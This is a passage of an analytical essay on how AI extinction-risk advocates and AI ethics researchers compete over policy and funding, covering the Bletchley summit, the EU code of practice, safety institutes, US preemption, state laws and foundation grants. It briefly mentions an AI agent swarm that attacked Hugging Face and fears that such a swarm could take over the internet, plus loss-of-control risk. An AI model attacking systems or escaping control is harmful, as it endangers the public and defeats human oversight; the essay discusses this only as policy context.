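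Now suppose Anna persuades Ben to count all the people who might live in the future, and they decide that L is a million times larger. The law's benefit now equals its harm if it lowers the probability by just 1 in 2 billion. Ben's estimate of the law's effect hasn't changed, but he now ought to support it enthusiastically, and to support it even if it did a thousand times as much present harm. Nobody can measure an effect of 1 in 2 billion, so nobody can show that a proposed law lacks one. Critics of longtermism fear that once L is large enough, a government could justify mass surveillance or permanent monopolies by saying that they might slightly lower the probability.

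A very large L can also count against a law, though, because d can be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely, for example by making everyone depend on a few models with the same flaws. If the law raises the probability of catastrophe by even 1 in 2 billion, the case against it is as strong as the earlier case for it. Anyone who relies on tiny probabilities therefore has to know whether a measure lowers or raises the risk, which is usually impossible when the effect is tiny.

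Most arguments for slowing AI development don't rely on tiny probabilities. Some advocates think a five-year delay would lower existential risk by around ten percentage points. If an existential catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, the original figure, the delay would prevent $10 trillion of harm on average, and the decision would hardly depend on counting future generations. The advocates' estimate may well be wrong, but one can argue with it by asking what people would do with the five years.

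The calculation doesn't address the objection about who bears the harm, so an ethicist may accept all of Anna's numbers and still oppose the law.

### Tracking and withholding chips

Controlling chips could make the other restrictions enforceable. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues report that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time. That is about two weeks of work for 10,000 chips, and that many chips are difficult to conceal. A government could require data centres to report any customer who used more than a set amount of computing power, then send someone to ask what the customer was using it for.

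Narayanan and Kapoor object that this requires surveillance. If the computing needed for large models fell as fast as it did for image classifiers, a job that needed 10,000 chips would need fewer than 230 seven years later. Inspectors would then have to watch far more customers, including many with no connection to frontier AI, and other countries would have to cooperate.

This objection is strongest against a system that tries to keep everyone from ever having an old capability, and weaker against one that monitors only the largest training runs at any given time. A report that a company rented 10,000 chips reveals very little about any private person, and is very different from the border surveillance or facial recognition that ethicists usually campaign against. However, a government may later extend the monitoring beyond the largest runs.

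Export controls are a different measure, because they deny people chips altogether. Kikar HaShabbat's *זה מתחיל להיות מלחיץ* describes Amodei's September plan as combining a slowdown among companies in democratic countries with keeping chips from China. The reasoning is that democracies can be careful only if nobody is about to overtake them. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times accused him of using "regulatory monopolies" to keep China down. That charge is to be expected from a state newspaper, but export controls do help the American companies that are already ahead, and they can deprive hospitals and universities in the excluded country as well as its military.

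Chip controls may also make it harder to reach the agreement with China on dangerous uses of AI that Amodei eventually wants, because a government that has just lost access to chips may be unwilling to sign one. The pressure could instead make China more willing to negotiate, and people who support both chip controls and an international slowdown are betting that it would.

### Who would run a slowdown

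The argument for slowing down is that safety research and regulation need time to catch up with what models can do. The 2023 pause letter called for a six-month pause, which didn't happen. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports Amodei's explanation of why things were different by 2026. He said the 2023 models were too weak to act coherently in the world, or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

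The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* was a more modest request than the 2023 letter, because people could sign it without wanting to slow AI yet. Its signatories, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, wanted a way to slow AI if that became necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

Amodei, who had signed it, went further in an essay on 12 September, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had come to worry that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He acknowledged that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits, or leave it to authoritarian governments.

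Amodei also asked for waivers from antitrust law so that competing companies could coordinate legally. Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a waiver. The request conflicts quite directly with the ethics side, since competition law is one of the main tools that people worried about corporate power want governments to use. The law is ordinarily meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products. A waiver might still be worth granting if it covered only safety measures and expired after a year or two, but companies tend to want to keep their exemptions.

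Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but said that both open and closed models had to thrive, and that "a handful of entities" must not control the frontier. Although Microsoft is itself a large company, his statement shows that the argument about concentration had spread well beyond ethicists and open-source developers.

The ethics side's response came mostly from individuals, such as Gebru, Hooker and Ramos. The large ethics organisations do not seem to have taken a prominent collective position. The main objection was to company leaders deciding how the slowdown would work.

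Karpf (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of this kind in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, and he is fairly generous to this one. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

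Karpf's best argument is about the independent evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them and can impose enormous fines, whereas an AI company that has invited its own evaluators can ask them to leave. Pay is also a problem. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that while sitting beside equally skilled employees will sooner or later apply for a job at Anthropic. If they earn as much as the employees, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

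This is a serious objection to the plan, but not to slowing down. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules, and mentions Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Extinction-risk researchers should want government enforcement too, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company they inspect is as likely to overlook a dangerous model as a discriminatory one. Most of his complaints would be answered if evaluators had public funding, a legal right to publish their findings, and a ban on moving straight to a company they inspect. All of these measures need a government willing to act, and when Amodei's essay came out, President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

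## Policy conflict over which harms laws and public institutes cover

Few ethicists think it is harmful to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but ethicists complain that officials often test for this and not for other harms. When a government leaves bias out of a law or an institute's remit, people who work on bias naturally suspect that someone gave it up in exchange for the rest.

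### Bletchley Park, 2023

Rishi Sunak's government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's official introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones. The summit's agenda was much narrower, and focused on frontier AI and two dangers, misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control.

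Their stated reason was that, although bias, misinformation and mass automation were real risks, other bodies were already dealing with them. They listed the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process, and at home the government's own white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work rather than duplicate it.

That division of labour is sensible if the other bodies do their share. But the white paper initially proposed no new AI law and left existing regulators to apply general principles, so it gave no new rights to workers sacked by an algorithm.

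Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the main signatories, including Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and union federations representing tens of millions of workers. The signatories called the summit a closed event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and complained that AI companies were helping to write the rules. They wanted to discuss harms such as dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on postcode, and predictive policing. They thought that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

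Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, made perhaps the best point against the agenda. She said British government bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias. A summit about the future models of a few companies let ministers avoid discussing their own software, though nothing shows that they chose the subject for this reason.

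The signatories also complained about who could attend. The government limited the summit to around 100 participants and arranged four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry body. None of these organisations is a union or a human-rights group, though the technology secretary held a roundtable with civil-society organisations. The government could have met this complaint quite easily, because a wider guest list would not have required a different agenda.

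The summit's agenda was a little broader than the critics feared. The UK government had promised some discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. Three were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, one was about risks to society, and the other four were about what companies, governments and scientists should do.

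Participants who discussed society used the word "existential" with more confidence than those who discussed losing control. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the society roundtable, and her summary describes known frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. According to the summary of the roundtable on losing control, current models posed no existential risk, but nobody could rule one out for future models, and restricting or even pausing some frontier development in the near term might be suitable.

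Still, the two subjects did not get equal priority. The UK government recorded in its chair's statement that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. The summit had two days and 100 seats, so time spent on loss of control left less for predictive policing. But the tradeoff was small, because nothing that governments agreed at Bletchley stopped them from passing laws on automated hiring soon afterwards.

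### Discrimination in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They have to assess and reduce these risks. The Act doesn't detail how, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply.

Much depends on how the Act defines a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

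People who want discrimination covered can cite the words "fundamental rights", while opponents can cite the word "specific", because employers and banks were discriminating with much cruder software long before frontier models existed.

The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of six systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. Some ethicists already objected, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), which argued that the list neglected documented harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". In their second draft, the experts divided the risks into a main list and a list of additional risks to consider, and put many concerns about fundamental rights on the additional list.

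The third draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, also made discrimination an optional risk. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out that only four risks were now compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The drafters did not say that discrimination was unimportant. They said that other laws dealt with it better, including other parts of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and its laws on large online platforms. This was much the same reason that British officials had given for the Bletchley agenda. In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the group went through these laws one by one and found large gaps in each:

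- The AI Act's rules on discrimination mostly apply to finished systems in "high-risk" uses. A company can build a product on a powerful model without the product counting as high-risk.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Many model developers run neither.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess fundamental rights at all.
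- Data protection law is relevant, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model.

A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model would therefore have to find and fix the model's biases itself, but the draft code gave it little right to the information it would need.

CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research which found that larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. This is only one finding about one kind of prejudice, but it is relevant because it concerns what happens as models improve.

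About sixteen organisations and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's-rights group 5Rights, protested to the European Commission in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected, among other things, that the drafters had made it optional to assess whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images. Several of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote separately that they had never intended assessments of fundamental rights to be voluntary. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in the drafting, also complained about the loss of transparency.

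The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is a compromise. Companies must still always assess the same four risks, but searching for other systemic risks is now compulsory too. In that search, they must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power.

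An example shows how the two lists differ. Suppose a company discovers that its new model gives job applicants lower ratings when they write in African-American English. The company has to consider this, because non-discrimination is one of the examples. It then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If an older and weaker model has the same bias, the company can argue that the risk isn't systemic, and the code requires nothing more. If the bias gets worse as its models improve, as in the research CDT cited, that argument is much harder to make.

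A company cannot opt out of assessing loss of control. It has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, even if its managers think the idea is absurd.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that the companies had also obtained important concessions. Both claims seem true, because discrimination is better placed in the final code than in the third draft but worse placed than in the first.

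### Who moved discrimination down the list

The people who wrote the code came from more than one faction, though an ethicist unhappy with it could still blame some of them. Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, chaired one of the three groups that wrote the safety chapter. Anderljung, whose paper had made the case for licensing frontier models, was a vice-chair of another. Schaake, who had led the society roundtable at Bletchley, chaired Anderljung's group.

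The chairs and vice-chairs gave a legal explanation, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They considered the link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission agreed, a company would find it easier to dismiss discrimination as a risk after a brief look, and the compromise in the final text would be worth less.

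The companies also applied pressure. According to the civil-society letter, supporters of the third draft argued that it would make compliance easy because it followed safety policies that many companies already had. Most of those policies didn't deal seriously with human rights, and Google's and Meta's left out bias altogether. The letter expressed fear that the chairs were weakening the code to persuade as many companies as possible to sign.

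This suggests that extinction-risk advocates may have affected the outcome more indirectly, without having to oppose protection against discrimination. For years they had urged companies to write policies about catastrophic risks, and several companies did. When the EU then looked for rules that companies would accept, the easiest option was to ask for what they were already doing.

Some groups concerned with advanced AI opposed the downgrade. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on rules for the most capable models, signed the civil-society letter. They aren't purely extinction-risk organisations, so their signatures don't prove that the whole community disliked the change, but they do show that a group can want strict rules on loss of control without accepting weaker protection of fundamental rights in exchange.

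Hugging Face objected to the list on different grounds. Its *EU AI Act* argued that the chosen risk categories would shut out smaller developers and researchers, and that companies should be free to focus on more immediate concerns. The company was defending open development more than protection against discrimination, and an ethicist's demand that developers assess more risks would have added to the burden on the same small developers.

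Staffing may matter more than the wording. The chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, out of 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. If most of the recruits are experts in cyberattacks and loss of control, they will notice when a company has tested poorly for those risks, but may well accept a superficial paragraph on discrimination.

### How two safety institutes lost bias

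Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The British institute's early plans included research on AI's effects on society as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

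Extinction-risk advocates had persuaded a government to set up an institute, and within 16 months it had dropped bias, which partly fits what ethicists had predicted. But the new remit didn't separate future harms from present ones. Kyle removed the kind of present harm that had become politically awkward, but he also gave the institute a team to study the criminal use of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are happening now.

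The timing of Kyle's announcement suggests he had other motives. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vance had said he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth. He also said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, which is an odd thing to say about a technical institute unless someone has accused such institutes of censorship, as American conservatives had. This doesn't prove that Kyle was trying to please Washington, but that is a better explanation than lobbying by people afraid of extinction, who had no obvious reason to care whether the institute also studied bias.

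The American change is even harder to blame on either community, since each lost language it favoured and neither had asked for that. In March 2025 the US institute's parent agency sent its outside research partners new terms that left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission was to help industry and to study national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

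However, the extinction-risk community benefited more from the changes. A government can easily describe a model that escapes its operators as a security problem, but would find it difficult to describe an unfair benefits decision that way. The British institute kept studying loss of control. Five months after it dropped bias, the chairs of the EU code praised it for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and urged the Commission to copy its methods. This does not show that the extinction-risk community caused the changes, though ethicists are unlikely to find that very reassuring.

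### Preemption

Preemption is a national law or order that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. It matters greatly to both communities in the United States because most of their successes have been in the states, as Congress has passed so little on AI.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill would have blocked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It would also have blocked any replacement California passed for SB 1047, which its governor had vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models that the state's legislature passed in June. Both communities therefore had the same reason to object.

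Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the moratorium, as did unions, civil-rights groups and children's charities. Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, campaigned against it, and the Future of Life Institute has also fought preemption. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote was probably the most effective thing the two communities had done on the same side, and they did not have to agree on the probability of extinction first. It was not a victory for AI safety or AI ethics in particular, because others had their own reasons. Republican governors disliked being told what their states could do, and some senators were mostly worried about children and about people copying musicians' voices.

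President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law himself, so he also asked for a proposed law to put to Congress.

The order proposed to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own purchase and use of AI. It made no exception for laws on discrimination or frontier models, and it criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name, claiming that the law might force models to give false answers. The administration had chosen the exceptions according to which protections were popular with its supporters, which left out a fairly large part of each community's agenda.

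Extinction-risk advocates might accept preemption of state laws in return for strong federal rules on frontier models. The closest thing to such an offer in 2025 came from Amodei. He called the ten-year moratorium far too blunt and proposed a national standard that would make developers disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks. He suggested that this standard could then supersede state laws.

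How worrying this is depends on which state laws Amodei meant. A federal rule on frontier transparency that replaced only state rules on the same subject would leave discrimination laws in place. If it replaced every state law about AI, a job applicant in Colorado would lose her protection against discrimination in exchange for federal officials being able to read Anthropic's safety plan. Amodei was writing about transparency, so the narrower reading is fairer to him. He also runs a company that would have to obey all the state laws, so an extinction-risk charity might bargain differently.

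Some people would still find the wider deal tempting. Anna, from the earlier example, thinks a good frontier law would prevent four times as much harm as Colorado's law does. She might therefore accept overriding Colorado's law to get one, even if she doesn't dislike it. Ethicists are right to be nervous about allies who reason like this.

But she has good reasons to refuse. Congress could pass weak rules on frontier models, or a later Congress could repeal them, and the states would still be unable to act. She would also have lost the support of the unions, children's charities and civil-rights groups that helped defeat the moratorium, and she would probably need them the next time a company wanted an exemption. Even for someone who cared only about extinction, the deal would be a bad one unless the federal rules were both strong and hard to undo.

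### Two kinds of state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all concern frontier models. The first two, signed in late 2025, require large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They do not apply to a landlord who screens tenants with an ordinary scoring program.

Colorado's law, by contrast, addresses discrimination rather than superintelligence. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It requires people who build or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating. It covers small employers with crude programs as well as large technology companies, which makes it useful to victims but unpopular with many businesses.

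The frontier laws seem to have met fewer obstacles. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to change their law, so they postponed it to June 2026. A month later, California's governor signed SB 53. These dates alone do not show that California's law advanced at the expense of Colorado's.

There is little reason to believe that the extinction-risk community caused the delay to Colorado's law. Legislators postponed it because businesses, and Governor Polis himself, thought it would be expensive and difficult to follow. Votes for a bill in California's legislature did not reduce the votes available in Colorado's. The frontier laws also faced less opposition because they affect a handful of very rich companies, some of which already did much of what the laws require. This is a discouraging lesson for anyone working on discrimination.

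Illinois gives some evidence that the two kinds of law can coexist, and that interest in frontier models does not have to come at the expense of protection at work. In August 2024, before the state's frontier bill, its governor signed a law against employers using AI in ways that discriminate. That law took effect in January 2026.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from advanced AI models, at the end of September 2025. In October he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Unions had strongly supported SB 7 and might understandably feel that he had chosen the other side.

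### How to recognise a trade

One way to test whether a successful measure came at the expense of an unsuccessful one is to ask whether the unsuccessful one would have done better if the other had never existed. If it would have failed anyway, there was no trade-off, and the successful measure just had more support.

Nobody can rerun a legislative session, but three kinds of evidence help:

1. **A shared limit.** The two measures had to fit into the same bill, budget or meeting, and there wasn't room for both.
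2. **A condition.** Somebody whose support was necessary offered it for one measure only if the other was dropped or weakened.
3. **A matching change.** One measure grew stronger in the same draft or negotiation in which the other grew weaker, and the people involved connect the two.

Newsom could have signed both SB 53 and SB 7, so one community's win and the other's loss in the same year don't show that one caused the other. He objected that SB 7 was too broad and put requirements on harmless tools, and he would presumably have thought so even if SB 53 had never been written. He may have been willing to annoy the technology industry only so many times in one autumn, but showing that would require a witness to the negotiations, or at least a lobbyist who remembered a deal being offered.

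The EU code is a less clear case. The chairs wanted companies to sign, and companies will accept only so much paperwork, so the harms competed for space to some extent. But if the drafters had deleted loss of control, their reading of the word "specific" would still have kept discrimination off the compulsory list, and applicants who write in African-American English would have been no better off.

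A federal law that combined strict rules for frontier models with preemption of state laws on discrimination would easily pass the test, because Congress would knowingly be offering one in exchange for the other. An extinction-risk group considering supporting such a bill could at least read the list of state laws it would override and ask the people who fought for those laws what they would lose.

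## Whether the two communities compete for the same money

It should be easier to find out whether extinction-risk research takes money from AI ethics than to trace political deals, which seldom leave a record, because foundations usually announce their grants. Much of the money for extinction-risk research probably wouldn't have gone to AI ethics anyway, since the biggest donors on each side have different aims and would be unlikely to fund the other. It is harder to say what happens when a funder has to divide one budget between them, or when one community has about ten times as much to spend as the other.

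### Complements, substitutes and earmarked money

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes people want less of the other, like tea and coffee, and complements if it makes them want more of the other, like printers and ink. Scott Alexander applied this distinction to worries in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). He was replying to defenders of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wanted people to worry about AI's present effects instead of superintelligence.

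Alexander pointed out that this would sound odd about almost anything else. Nobody says that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Those two concerns are probably complements, because anger about one kind of abuse makes people more willing to believe in the other. Nor does anyone say that Americans should worry less about obstruction in Congress and more about new COVID variants in poor countries. In theory those two compete for newspaper columns, but only in the way that grapes and rockets compete for land and labour. He found it suspicious that the two worries about AI were supposed to be substitutes when almost no other concerns are.

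Alexander conceded that money might be different. A charity with a budget for disability has to choose between researching cures and supporting people who are disabled now, so a dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. But he didn't think anyone had a budget like that for AI. Extinction-risk research got its money from donors like Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism. If the fund gave up on AI, Alexander expected it to turn to nuclear war or pandemics, because its donors want to prevent catastrophes. Musk might spend his money on an unrelated engineering project. Alexander saw no reason for either to give the money to people who study algorithmic bias.

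So someone who wants more help for workers displaced by AI would do better to approach donors who already care about unemployment. This seems like good advice, but Alexander had no figures, only a plausible account of what two donors wanted. Musk later founded an AI company, which wasn't one of the guesses. The argument also applies only to donors who have already chosen a cause. A newly rich engineer with vague worries about AI might give to either community, depending on which one talks to her first.

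### Diversion and spillover

Alarm about extinction could cost ethicists money or attract more of it, and Häggström regards the net effect as an empirical question.

A simple formula makes this easier to discuss. Suppose funding for extinction-risk work rises by X. Donors would otherwise have given a share d of that money to ethics work, so ethics loses dX. The publicity also persuades other donors to give more to ethics, and this spillover is worth a share s of X. Ethics funding then changes by

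(s − d)X.

Here are some invented numbers for an increase of $100 million:

| | Diverted share (d) | Spillover share (s) | Change in ethics funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 1 | 0 | −$100 million |
| Earmarked money | 0 | 0 | none |
| Mostly earmarked, a few undecided donors | 0.05 | 0 | −$5 million |
| The same, with spillover | 0.05 | 0.08 | +$3 million |

People who make the distraction argument about money often talk as if total funding were fixed. Alexander thinks the money is earmarked. Most of the interesting disagreement is about small values of d and s, which are very hard to measure.

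The formula compares ethics funding with what it would have been without the extinction-risk community, not with last year's total. If funding rises from $50 million to $60 million but would otherwise have reached $70 million, the extinction-risk community has cost the ethicists $10 million. Nobody can observe the $70 million, so grant totals are good evidence that funding has not collapsed but poor evidence that none of it was diverted.

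### Who pays for extinction-risk work

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

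Some of the grants are very large for research charities. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, is getting $160 million. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved this grant 12 days after first speaking with him.

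Other donors have given less, but still substantial sums. According to *Closing the Gap*, a blog essay by bradleclerc on the two communities' funders, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $152 million since 2019. The Future of Life Institute has relied mostly on a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It seems very unlikely that this money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics work such as audits of hiring software.

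The growth in Coefficient Giving's other budgets supports Alexander's guess about where the money would go instead. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. It is also spending significantly more on global health and farm animals. If it lost interest in AI, these causes would be next to receive the money, so d is probably close to zero for this donor.

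Competition may be greater for new donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice the previous year's amount, though this covers all its causes, not only AI. The organisation is also preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, much of which would presumably come from people who own shares in AI companies. Some will already be committed to preventing extinction. Others may just feel they ought to do something about the technology that made them rich, and both communities could reasonably hope to persuade them.

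### Who pays for ethics work

The main American donors to AI ethics are older foundations with broad social aims. Their grants to the field's best-known organisations used to be quite small. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years and DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. The MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR another $1 million over two years.

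These donors' next grants after the extinction headlines of spring 2023 were larger, which suggests the headlines had not frightened them away from present harms. In August 2023 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, compared with $114,000 before. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, which raised its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. MacArthur increased its two-year grant to AI for the People from $200,000 to $350,000.

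That October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical existential harms above existing ones moved valuable resources elsewhere. The grants show that funders didn't immediately leave AI ethics, but the one her organisation had received two months earlier doesn't prove her wrong. It might have been larger without the pause letter, and because foundations take months to decide, Ford may have settled on the amount before anyone had heard of the letter.

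Larger sums followed in November 2023, when ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's five subjects as democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Its examples of security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which have little to do with the risk of a machine resisting being switched off.

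The coalition made its first joint grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* names ten organisations that got $500,000 each, including DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another $3 million went to a project that will hold public library discussions on how people's communities could influence AI. The coalition set aside $10 million for an open competition.

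Members also make their own grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and AI, and $1 million for the Pulitzer Center to support journalists who report on AI's effects. Europe has a similar alliance. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*, the fund and its 17 partners supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries that year.

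### Ten to one, roughly

bradleclerc writes that the coalition's $500 million is about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year. This compares five years of one side's money with one year of the other's, and uses an estimate that turned out to be far too low. Spread evenly, Humanity AI's promise is worth $100 million a year, so Coefficient Giving alone is committing about ten times as much in 2026.

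Ten to one is still a very rough ratio. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* explains that each coalition member must make grants in at least one of the five subjects. A grant to protect artists from imitation therefore counts, but so might much work on schools that few AI ethics researchers would consider part of their field. The foundations call the money new, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of it would have gone to these subjects anyway.

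Coefficient Giving's total includes grants that organisations will spend over several years, and the description of what it covers doesn't mention policy work. Outsiders can't easily check the total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which adds up the grants in Coefficient Giving's public database, warns that the result leaves out an unknown amount of non-public grants. These missing grants may partly explain why bradleclerc credits the funder with only $50 million to $63 million for 2024, when the funder's own figure is $168 million. Neither side's total includes what governments, universities and companies spend.

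Even so, the ratio affects the formula's result. Coefficient Giving's spending will rise by at least $649 million between 2025 and 2026. If just 2% of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have supported ethics, ethics would lose about $13 million, or 13% of what Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. The 2% is invented, and a spillover of 2% would cancel out the loss. But the calculation shows that even if nearly all of this money is earmarked, the remainder could be large relative to a small field's budget.

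Very few large donors seem to support both communities. Among Humanity AI's first grantees, the Partnership on AI, where companies and charities do research together, probably comes closest to serving both. This separation limits the competition for grants, but it can also make projects that involve both fields harder to fund. bradleclerc gives the example of a researcher who wants to look inside a language model to find out how it represents race. An extinction-risk funder may think the project is about justice and therefore for someone else to fund, while a social-justice foundation may have no staff who can judge the technical part. The example is hypothetical, and a determined applicant could probably get the money by describing the project differently to each funder. Still, it suggests that some useful work suffers because the pools of money are too separate, which is the opposite of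 what the distraction argument predicts.

### Budgets that somebody has to divide

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) uses public money to fund research on both AI safety and fairness, so spending more on safety could well leave less for fairness. In 2019 it started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, and each planned to contribute $10 million. In 2023 it started a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share was only for safety, so fairness researchers can't have lost the whole $20 million, though they may have lost some of the NSF's share.

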